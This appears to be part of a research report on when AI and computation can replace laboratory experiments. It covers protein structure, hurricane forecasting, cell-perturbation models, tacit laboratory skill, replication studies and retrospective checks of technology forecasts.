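AlphaFold learned from two large archives. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. Gene sequencing had also produced huge collections of protein sequences. Comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues about their shape, because when two distant parts of a chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other.

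Two of the five properties were missing. Checking a prediction for a new protein was slow, and physical simulations of folding were too slow or inaccurate for most proteins. The public archive where biologists had collected five decades of experimental results made up for both. A developer could hide a known structure from the program, ask for a prediction and score it within seconds. Protein structure prediction therefore still depended on physical iteration, which biologists had already done. Someone who looked only at how long it took to determine a new structure would have made far too cautious a forecast.

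AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. Google DeepMind considers this one reason researchers value it, since they can see when to turn to other methods. But a protein's structure is only part of what a drug designer needs. Although scientists have known the structure of myoglobin since the 1950s, Cutts and colleagues still needed laboratory experiments to find out which DNA strands would bind to it.

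### Hurricanes: a physical subject with fast answers

Weather forecasters have long predicted hurricanes by simulating the physics of the atmosphere. Coarse global models predict a storm's path best because global currents steer it. Forecasters have used finer local models to predict its strength, which depends on processes around its core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single AI model that predicts both. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts, a gain that used to take about a decade. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for a storm, up from 50.

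A model's developers may adjust it until it does well on past storms, so its results in the 2026 season are stronger evidence of its accuracy. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30% smaller at five days than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. On strength, it only matched the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than either.

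Hurricane forecasters have long archives of data and can check their predictions quickly. DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right, and nobody has to build or buy anything to check it. Forecasters issue a new prediction every few hours, so they can check dozens against a single storm.

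The simulator also helped indirectly, because the AI system, though much faster than the physics models, learned partly from their output. The abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* describes the training material as "global analysis data", which meteorologists produce by combining observations with a physics model that fills in the places where nobody took a measurement.

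AI models have also differed widely in how well they predict storm strength, even though all of them could be checked equally fast. According to Lowry, the European weather centre's AI model did well on storm paths in 2025 but was worse on strength than a simple average of past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. One likely reason is that coarse atmospheric data smooths out a storm's small, violent core. DeepMind added historical storm records, which list measured or estimated wind speeds, and its model did much better. The European centre's correction cut the error to a third when its developers tested it on 2025 storms. With fast checking, a team can quickly find out that its model is wrong, but to fix the model it still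 needs data that contain the right answer.

DeepMind's success in predicting storm strength surprised some specialists. Meteorologists had considered very fine resolution the main requirement, and DeepMind's model works on squares 28 kilometres across. DeepMind does not fully understand why this resolution is enough.

### Cell response: plenty of data, but mostly of the wrong kind

Drug researchers want to know what happens in a cell when they turn a gene up or down. About 19,000 genes form more than 180 million pairs, so a program that could predict the result of changing any pair would save a great deal of laboratory work. Several teams have built foundation models for cells, which learn general patterns from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. The teams hoped the models would learn how cells work in the way that language models learn how text works.

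Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Their main dataset came from a laboratory that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a human leukaemia cell line, then measured the activity of 19,264 genes. The models could learn from all the single changes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

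They compared the models with two methods that use no information about pairs at all. One predicts that nothing changes. The other, the additive method, adds the effects of the two single changes on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of some third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. In symbols, the prediction is

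*ŷ* = *y*ᴬ + *y*ᴮ − *y*⁰

where *y*ᴬ and *y*ᴮ are the measured activities after each single change and *y*⁰ is the activity in untouched cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive method. The error here was the distance between the predicted and measured activity of the 1,000 most active genes, but other measures gave the same overall result.

The additive method is hard to beat because adding the separate effects of two gene changes usually gives about the right answer. The joint effect clearly differed from the sum in only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, about 4%. These exceptions, called interactions, are what a biologist would most want a model to find, but none of the models found them better than the method that predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and were usually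 wrong when they did.

The second test was to predict the effects of changing single genes that the model had never seen changed, using three datasets from two types of cell. No deep learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the changes in the training data. The linear model describes each measured gene and each altered gene with ten numbers and fits a table of weights to connect them. One version that had learned its description of the altered genes from experiments on the other type of cell consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on large atlases of unaltered cells helped only a little.

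This suggests that the models had plenty of data but too little of the right kind. An atlas shows which genes tend to be active together, but it does not directly show what happens when somebody changes one. The archives used to train AlphaFold and WeatherNext contain examples of what the models predict: protein sequences with their structures, and one day's weather followed by the next day's. The equivalent for cells would be records of how they responded to past alterations. The existing records are also scattered. *TxPert*, a paper from the company Valence Labs, points out that most teams train and test their models on one dataset at a time, which makes it hard for the models to generalise.

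Other groups have found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, reports a simple method that outperforms the best deep learning models. *Systema* (2025) reports that averages performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. Altered cells often differ from unaltered ones in the same general ways, whichever gene was changed, and an average captures those differences.

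That result is also a reason to be careful about the comparison. The average predicts the same response for every unseen gene, so it is useless for deciding which gene to try next, however small its error. A deep learning model might have a larger error and still rank genes better. *PerturBench* (2024) criticises earlier comparisons, including the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for relying on squared error alone. The published version of the Ahlmann-Eltze study added a correlation measure and reached the same conclusion, but correlation does not settle the matter either. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and its authors "feel the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports another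 success for a simple method, on the related problem of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets and did not remove experiments in which the genetic change might have failed. But they asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a careless test less likely. They also suggest that earlier studies looked impressive partly because of weak comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) tested its model on single genes against another deep learning model, a "no change" prediction and a method based on a network of genes, but not against a simple average.

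A lack of parallel trials cannot explain the disappointing results. The screens in the GEARS study altered more than 1,000 genes each and measured over 170,000 cells. That is far more than most laboratory sciences can do at once, but still small compared with 180 million pairs.

AI can help wet-lab biologists without predicting a cell's whole response. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's choices worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is thin evidence of a general advantage, because it covers only five drugs and the account comes from the developer. It does illustrate how better choices could reduce *n*, although all five drugs still had to be tested.

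### Older evidence from industry

Economists and management researchers were asking why some technologies improve faster than others long before the current AI models. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, studied 23 projects in which drug companies developed manufacturing processes, some for traditional chemical drugs and others for biotechnology products. He wanted to know whether a company could save time by experimenting more in the laboratory before moving to the production site. He called this "learning-before-doing" and used the term again in the title of Pisano (1996), *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology*.

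More emphasis on laboratory work went with faster development for chemical drugs but made no apparent difference for biotechnology drugs. Pisano attributes this to chemists understanding their processes well enough to predict from a laboratory result what would happen in the factory, while biotechnology was still more of an art. This is another example of predictive validity, but here the cheap test is itself a physical experiment, which can also be a poor simulation of the factory. However, the study covered only 23 projects, the companies were not assigned their methods at random, and biotechnology has had three decades to mature since then.

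In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues attribute differences in how fast technologies improve to their design. They model a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. An inventor picks a component at random and tries a change, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of that component and its dependents falls.

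Let *d* now stand for the number of components in each cluster, and γ for how hard it is to improve a single component. As the cost *c* falls, a further improvement becomes both rarer and smaller. The chance that a random change helps is roughly proportional to *c*^(γ*d*), because all *d* new costs have to be low together, and the typical saving is proportional to *c*. Multiplying the two gives the rate of improvement per attempt:

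d*c*/d*t* ≈ −*Kc*^(γ*d*+1)

Here *t* counts the attempts and *K* is a constant. After many attempts, the solution approaches *c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)), so halving the cost takes 2^(γ*d*) times as many attempts in total. With γ = 1, that is twice as many if the components are independent, but eight times as many if they come in clusters of three. With clusters of three, an inventor who had made 100 attempts would need 700 more. These would take about 12 minutes on a computer at one second each, but 19 years in a laboratory at ten days each, one after another.

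When the clusters differ in size, the component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the cost. Progress then comes in large steps separated by long pauses, so a smooth trend would be a poor guide for forecasting. The model may also explain why engineers get further with a modular machine than biologists do with a cell, whose many parts affect one another. This is only an analogy, since the model is about lowering costs, not predicting biology. The model also assumes blind trial and error, whereas an inventor or AI system that understands the technology can skip most bad attempts.

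In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), Richard Nelson asks why medicine has advanced so much further than education. More research money and stronger science explain part of the gap, but Nelson argues that strong science is partly a result of being able to experiment well. When people can vary one thing, get a clear and reliable result, and repeat it elsewhere, they build up knowledge that guides the next attempt.

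Scurvy is Nelson's best example. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented it long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is a well-defined substance and a ship's crew could see whether it worked. A teaching method is much harder to specify. It depends on the teacher and the class, its effects may take years to appear, and a method that succeeds in one school often fails in another. Treatments for breast cancer are well-defined physical procedures, yet Nelson notes that doctors had disputed their value for decades because the evidence was unclear. On this view, the important difference is how clear the feedback is, which varies even within medicine.

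Nelson calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it would be hard to test because fields with clear feedback also tend to attract money and talent. Still, it fits the hurricane case well. It also considers whether a result obtained in one place holds in another, which the five properties leave out.

### Scoring the four cases

| Property | Mathematics | Protein structure | Hurricane forecasting | Cell response |
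|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fast checking | Yes: formal check in 17 hours | Slow for new proteins, instant for archived ones | Yes: the storm settles it within days | No: each new genetic change needs cell work |
| Store of good data | Yes: the published literature | Yes: about 170,000 structures | Yes: nearly 5,000 storms and global records | Partly: many cells, few of them altered |
| Faithful simulator | Not needed | No | Yes, but slow | No |
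| Low noise | Yes | Mostly | Partly: weather is chaotic | No |
| Parallel trials | Yes: about 10,000 agents | Yes, across many laboratories | Forecasts yes, storms no | Yes: over 1,000 changes in one screen |
| Result so far | Navier–Stokes problem solved | Predictions often close to experiment | Better than official forecasts on path, level on strength | No consistent gain over simple methods |

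Good data and low noise distinguish the successes from the failure better than a faithful simulator or parallel trials do. Protein structure prediction succeeded without a faithful simulator, and predictions about cells failed even though cell researchers can run many trials in parallel. Experiments by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues give some direct support for the importance of data, since records of altered cells improved predictions while atlases of unaltered cells barely helped.

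The scheme is much weaker than the table suggests. Five yes-or-no properties can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only four cases, all chosen after the results were known. Many other properties, such as how much money developers had spent, would separate the three successes from the one failure just as well. The scoring also allows too much freedom. It is easy now to call the protein archive "good" and the cell atlases only partly good, but the people who trained foundation models on millions of cells presumably thought their data were good too. A stricter rule would be to check, before anyone trains a model, whether the archive contains many past examples of exactly what the model has to predict.

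Whether computation can replace experiments also depends on how the task is defined. Computation does well at predicting what shape a protein chain will take, but it would do much worse at predicting which molecule will bind to the protein, or whether that molecule will cure anyone. Hurricane forecasters only have to predict a storm. If they had to weaken one, they would need experiments on storms, and records of past storms would help them far less.

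The scheme is almost no help in predicting when a breakthrough will come. In 2014 the Protein Data Bank already held 100,000 structures, CASP was 20 years old, and protein structure would have scored nearly the same as it did in 2020. A forecaster using this table might have picked the right field but, like many experts, expected the breakthrough decades later than it came.

A fairer test would score fields, such as AI-designed drugs or robot-run materials research, before their results are known. Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes offers another test. If lack of data is the main obstacle, deep learning models should begin to beat simple averages as laboratories record responses to many more genetic changes. If the data grow tenfold and simple averages are still more accurate, noise or model design would be a better explanation.

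## Case studies: laboratory skill that written instructions did not convey

Sometimes a team has the published method, the right equipment and plenty of time, and still cannot get an experiment to work. These failures count as extra cycles in the formula *n*(*d* + *e*), and someone who had read only the published method would have no reason to forecast them. Sociologists and biologists have studied a few such failures closely enough to learn what the written instructions left out.

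### A laser that worked only for people who had seen one

In January 1970, news spread that a Canadian government laboratory had built a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser used pulses too short for an arc to form. It was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

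Building a TEA laser was much harder for people who had not built one before. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, and many still failed several times first. Two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

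Collins named one of the missing details decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. People who worked from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left a long wire running up to the top electrode. A long wire has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed a very sudden pulse. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it, whether or not they knew why it mattered.

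Written instructions could also make building a laser look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

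The laboratories in Collins's study withheld information from each other partly because they were competitors, which complicates the case. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Papers that deliberately left out details would fail their readers even if every missing fact were easy to put into words. Personal contact was also not strictly necessary, since a French laboratory and a British government one built the more complicated version without it, at most six months after the Canadians. Collins also grants that a new experimental technique was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge.

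### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The second case involved much less secrecy. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. They measure this with the quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the ringing fades more slowly. A team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million.

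To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal vibrating and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Almost every mistake lets energy leak and makes the result too low. A good reading takes about 20 minutes, so the time each measurement takes cannot explain the delay.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group then worked alone for three weeks with a Russian crystal and twenty different suspensions, but reached only 20 million. The Moscow physicist then checked the notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and in June, after another week's work, the group measured more than 100 million. A member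 of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000, working-paper version) describes many small details that the visits supplied. Glasgow had hung its crystals from steel piano wire, while the visitor used fine Chinese silk on a much shorter loop. He repeatedly made tiny adjustments to the clamp. He also halved the pumping time of about two and a half hours, because a rough vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. The Glasgow group would accept a value that had come up repeatedly in one morning, but he kept varying the set-up for days before he believed it.

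Grease is the clearest example of a detail that was published but still did not get through to readers. The Moscow team wrote in its 1985 book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book did not specify how much to use, and the Glasgow physicists had been using a different grease. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. The visitor ran a greased thread around the crystal, removed it, and hung the crystal on a finer thread that sat in the faint track of fat. Sometimes he instead wiped the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the track by eye. They also found that some people's skin grease worked better than others', and recorded in the laboratory notebook whose they had used.

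The Glasgow group also kept trying because of the visits. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian values were real, although they had not seen one measured, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. A group without that confidence might reasonably have concluded that the result was wrong. Early failures look much the same to an outsider whether the result is false or the experimenters lack the skill to reproduce it, so a forecaster cannot learn much from them alone.

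Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had limited contact between the two sides, Western groups had been trying for only some of those years, and they suspected that the Russians had special crystals. An Australian group briefly reported success in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

Collins suggests that scientists should publish how difficult an experiment was, as well as how they did it. In his made-up example, the first success takes 165 runs of about a working day each, while a new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, or 14 hours in total. Someone who saw only the second figure would underestimate the time a newcomer needs for a first success by a factor of about 100.

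### Stirred tissue and matched worms

Cell sorting, unlike the techniques in the two physics cases, was neither new nor rare. Biologists have used machines that sort fluorescently labelled cells since the late 1970s, according to *Practical Issues in High-Speed Cell Sorting* (2010). Yet in 2014 Hines, Bissell and colleagues reported that two laboratories, one at Berkeley and one in Boston, could not get matching results from the same breast tissue with the same protocol.

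The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) describes two groups that spent a year going through every part of a cell-sorting experiment to find out why their results differed. The cause was that they stirred the tissue at different speeds while breaking it down into single cells, before sorting. According to a reader's comment on the article, comparing the written protocols had not revealed the difference, and the groups saw it only when they did the experiment side by side. David Crotty, the article's author, thinks it took so long because stirring is so basic that everybody suspected the more complicated steps first.

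A stirring speed is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. Collins calls this problem "mismatched salience", in which the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't think to mention a detail and the learner doesn't think to ask. Another remedy is to choose a method that tolerates small differences in technique. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* (2016) compared ways of breaking down mouse breast tissue. A slow overnight method gave consistent results and was easy to adopt. The published fast methods released very few of one important cell type, and the researchers concluded that these methods were hard to use without every detail from their developers.

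Some hidden differences between laboratories come from materials rather than skill. Crotty knew of laboratories whose results changed with the batch of collagen, or with the ions in the local water after a move to another university. *Eicosanoid Content in Fetal Calf Serum Accounts for Reproducibility Challenges* identifies a similar problem in serum, a common ingredient of the liquid in which cells grow. If the serum were the problem, better training would not help, although a supplier with stricter quality control might. Even when five groups shared their protocols, reagents and cell lines, in a test that Olena describes in *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed*, they measured different responses to cancer drugs.

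Research on ageing in worms had a similar reputation. One laboratory would report that a chemical made worms live longer, and others would fail to see the effect. Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips ran a joint programme in three laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, to test such chemicals on 22 strains from three species. In a statement from the Buck Institute, where Lithgow worked, Driscoll said that the laboratories came close to identical results by documenting everything they did in unprecedented detail. Driscoll did not credit the discovery of any one missing step. This is good evidence that much of what the laboratories had been doing differently could be written down.

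Some variation remained even after the laboratories had documented and matched their methods. Results agreed closely between the three sites but rather poorly between individual trials, so a single trial would have been a poor guide to a chemical's effect. The remedy is to run more trials, each of which takes a worm's lifetime. Six of the ten chemicals lengthened life in at least one strain, though Phillips told the University of Oregon that what works in a worm may not work in mice or humans.

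### How crafts become routine

In each of these cases, somebody eventually found details that could be written in a sentence or two. Once a detail is known, nobody needs to discover it again, so it would be a mistake for forecasters to treat tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier.

Collins describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People can meet, watch each other and notice what they had failed to mention, as in Glasgow. Scientists can work out why a habit matters and then write it down. A habit can spread from person to person until most people in the field have it, even if nobody can explain it. Or somebody can build the skill into a product, so that the user no longer needs it.

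Within about six years of the first working TEA laser, a laboratory could buy one without having the skill to build it. The Canadian laboratory first ran one in early 1968, and the first full journal article appeared in June 1970. None were on the market in the summer of 1971. By the time Collins published in 1974, two or three firms were selling them, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Written instructions were also improving. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but the first thing one American group did after reading it was telephone its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

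Cell sorting took the same path over a longer period. Faster electronics and data processing made high-speed sorting possible, and many institutes now run central facilities where, as the University of Oxford explains, groups share the cost of the machines and of expert operators. A biologist can hand over a tube of cells without learning to run the sorter. Tissue preparation is also increasingly automatic. The *Cell Sorting Guidelines* from Cincinnati Children's offer to lend users a machine that breaks tissue down with built-in programs, which standardises the kind of step that delayed Berkeley and Boston by a year.

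Video is a cheaper solution, but its value depends on what the camera operator chooses to film. In the discussion below Crotty's article, the founder of JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, wrote that it was publishing 70 videos a month and that 650 universities and colleges subscribed. Crotty doubted that a video would have helped in the Berkeley case, because editors cut out generic steps such as stirring. JoVE addressed this problem with a separate library of basic procedures. But a film of someone else stirring would not have shown the two groups that their own stirring differed, though a stirrer that automatically logged its speed might have.

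A fault in a commercial laboratory product reaches every customer. Martha Stampfer of Berkeley Lab developed a growth medium and a supply of human breast cells that went on sale in the mid-1980s, so laboratories that had struggled to grow such cells could buy what they needed. Berkeley Lab's *Normal Is Good* (2018) reports that Stampfer and colleagues had realised more than ten years earlier that cells grown in the medium were highly abnormal and even had some traits of cancer. Companies were still selling them as normal in 2018, although Stampfer and James Garbe had by then developed a better medium. The product had made the experiment easy to repeat but not a good model of the body. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, its predictive validity was low.

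A technique's age therefore helps a forecaster judge how much hidden skill might delay a project. Hidden skill is unlikely to be the main source of delay if the project relies on methods that firms have sold for a decade, but the first groups to try a method that one laboratory published last year may lose months. Some laboratory work will always be non-routine because, as Collins points out, new experiments keep passing through a stage in which nobody fully understands them.

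### How often hidden details matter

Case studies can show that hidden skill exists and trace how it passes from one person to another in a way that no survey could. But forecasters can't use them to estimate how often hidden skill causes trouble, because difficult cases are more likely to be studied and published than protocols that work right away. Collins chose the laser partly because the skill would be easy to see there, and the stirring problem became a paper because it had taken a year to solve.

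The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives a better idea of how often written instructions fall short, because its researchers chose their experiments before knowing which would be difficult. They set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 of the most influential cancer biology papers of 2010 to 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that they could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the original paper alone. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, some or a moderate number for 137, and extensive clarifications for 39.

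Most of the missing details were mundane. Papers left out catalogue numbers, cell density, the number of cells injected into each mouse, or the day a measurement was taken. The project asked the original scientists for these details. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they were not at all helpful or did not reply. These details could have been written down, and requiring papers to include them would fix much of the problem. The figure of zero also reflects a demanding standard, since the team wanted to settle every step in advance for outside reviewers.

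The next stage is better evidence of knowledge that is harder to write down. By then the team had filled the gaps as well as it could, often had the original materials, and had put its protocols through expert review. Of the 76 experiments it started, only 25 ran as planned. The other 51 needed changes, and the team made all the necessary changes in 21, some in 18, and none in 12.

One successful repair was to an experiment that tested a drug on mice with tumour cells engineered to glow, so that researchers could follow the disease with a camera. The team kept to the original timing, and the mice became ill, but the camera detected no glow. The researchers selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a new schedule, and completed the experiment. In another case, they needed at least 80% of the cells to carry an added gene but never reached that level, even with new cells and advice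 from the original scientists. They gave up as costs rose, without testing the original finding.

These numbers do not measure tacit skill directly. A protocol may fail because it omits something that nobody noticed, because the new team made a mistake, or because the original result was never sound. Nosek and Errington (2017) write in *Making sense of replications* that researchers can rarely tell which from the results. Some of the changes were very small, such as a different concentration of antibody. But an experiment that ran smoothly could still have given a different answer because of an unnoticed detail like the stirring speed.

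The 143 experiments that the project never completed can't all be counted as failures of skill either. The team dropped some that were still viable to save money for others that were further along. Once experimental work on a paper had begun, the final data took 90 weeks on average to deliver, but paperwork also caused delays. In one case, the original scientists had agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the experiment needed. More than a year later, the legal agreement to transfer it was still unfinished, so the team remade the plasmid itself.

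## Historical records: past technology forecasts checked against events

People still joke about the forecasts of underwater cities and helicopter commuting because those forecasts failed. We can't estimate how often forecasters are wrong from a list of famous blunders. That requires checking every forecast in a collection of old ones, including the dull ones, as a few researchers have done.

### A hundred forecasts from 1967

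In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). About 45 of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as a pass.

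Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. None of the other groups, which included health, biotechnology, transport, materials and lifestyle, did better than 50%. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were two about human hibernation, one about cheap missile defence, and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and power.

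Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably did not mean something weaker. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were even more likely. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

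The grading seems fairly robust. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, thought Albright's result surprisingly low, so he graded the hundred forecasts himself. He found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and that another 25% were close.

Every item on the list predicted that something would happen, so a wrong forecast could only be too bold, and the list cannot show which technologies Kahn and Wiener failed to expect. Kay (1998) approaches that question in *The future is not what it used to be* by asking what someone in 1966 would have expected from the pace of change up to then. They would have expected far more than happened in new materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated only electronics. Kay also points out that some of the failures were matters of taste. For example, automated grocery stores were feasible by 1998, but people did not want them.

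Albright attributes the success of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts to long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967. Each fall in cost let more people use and improve the technology, which kept the trend going. This progress still depended on physical work. Engineers improved computer chips over decades by making and testing them in factories, and satellites and lasers are physical products too. On Albright's account, a steady trend in the very thing they were forecasting helped Kahn and Wiener, and a laboratory science could have such a trend as well.

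### Whether and when

A forecast that gives a date can be wrong because the event never happens or because it happens at another time. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested how nine features of a forecast relate to its accuracy. The team worked for a consultancy that the US Defense Department had hired to find out which forecasting methods it could trust. They studied 310 forecasts that they could check against published evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

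The analysts counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A 1990 forecast for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones only 14%. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them more years of leeway.

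Only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts, such as those that extended a measured trend, were the most accurate, mainly because they were better at predicting when something would happen. Experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies also did better than others, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Because robots are physical machines, this result also counts against dividing technologies into easy software and difficult hardware.

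Fye and colleagues found that predicted events came early as often as they came late, but nobody can measure how late an event is until it happens. A forecast of cheap fusion power for 2000 has no measurable timing error, because cheap fusion power still has not arrived. The even split therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts and is weaker evidence against an optimistic bias than it seems.

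Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for forecasts of ten years or more, including ones about population, energy and the economy. The team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435. Timing errors were again evenly split between too early and too late. Forecasts that extended trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than those of about ten, so much of the loss of accuracy in the earlier study may happen within the first decade or so.

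### Weapons and sensors

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts that looked further ahead and scored much higher. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to the scientists who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76.

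This is the closest any of these archives comes to comparing information with physical effects. The 38 forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87. The 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets averaged only 0.50. The gap is probably not due to chance (p = 0.004), although the evidence is weaker if half-right forecasts count as wrong (p = 0.035).

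The standard was also generous. A technology counted as available if any developed country had tested a complete system, sold one or put one into experimental use. It did not have to be cheap, common or useful in a war. It could also have arrived any number of years early, whereas Fye and colleagues would have marked a forecast wrong if the event came ten years early. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army buys a weapon depends partly on politics. Their results are therefore mostly about what engineers could build, and forecasts of a new weapon's effect on wars might have been much less accurate.

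### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. He wanted to know how well people who think about the future for fun can predict it. The three writers were famous for their stories, so they had not been selected for the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

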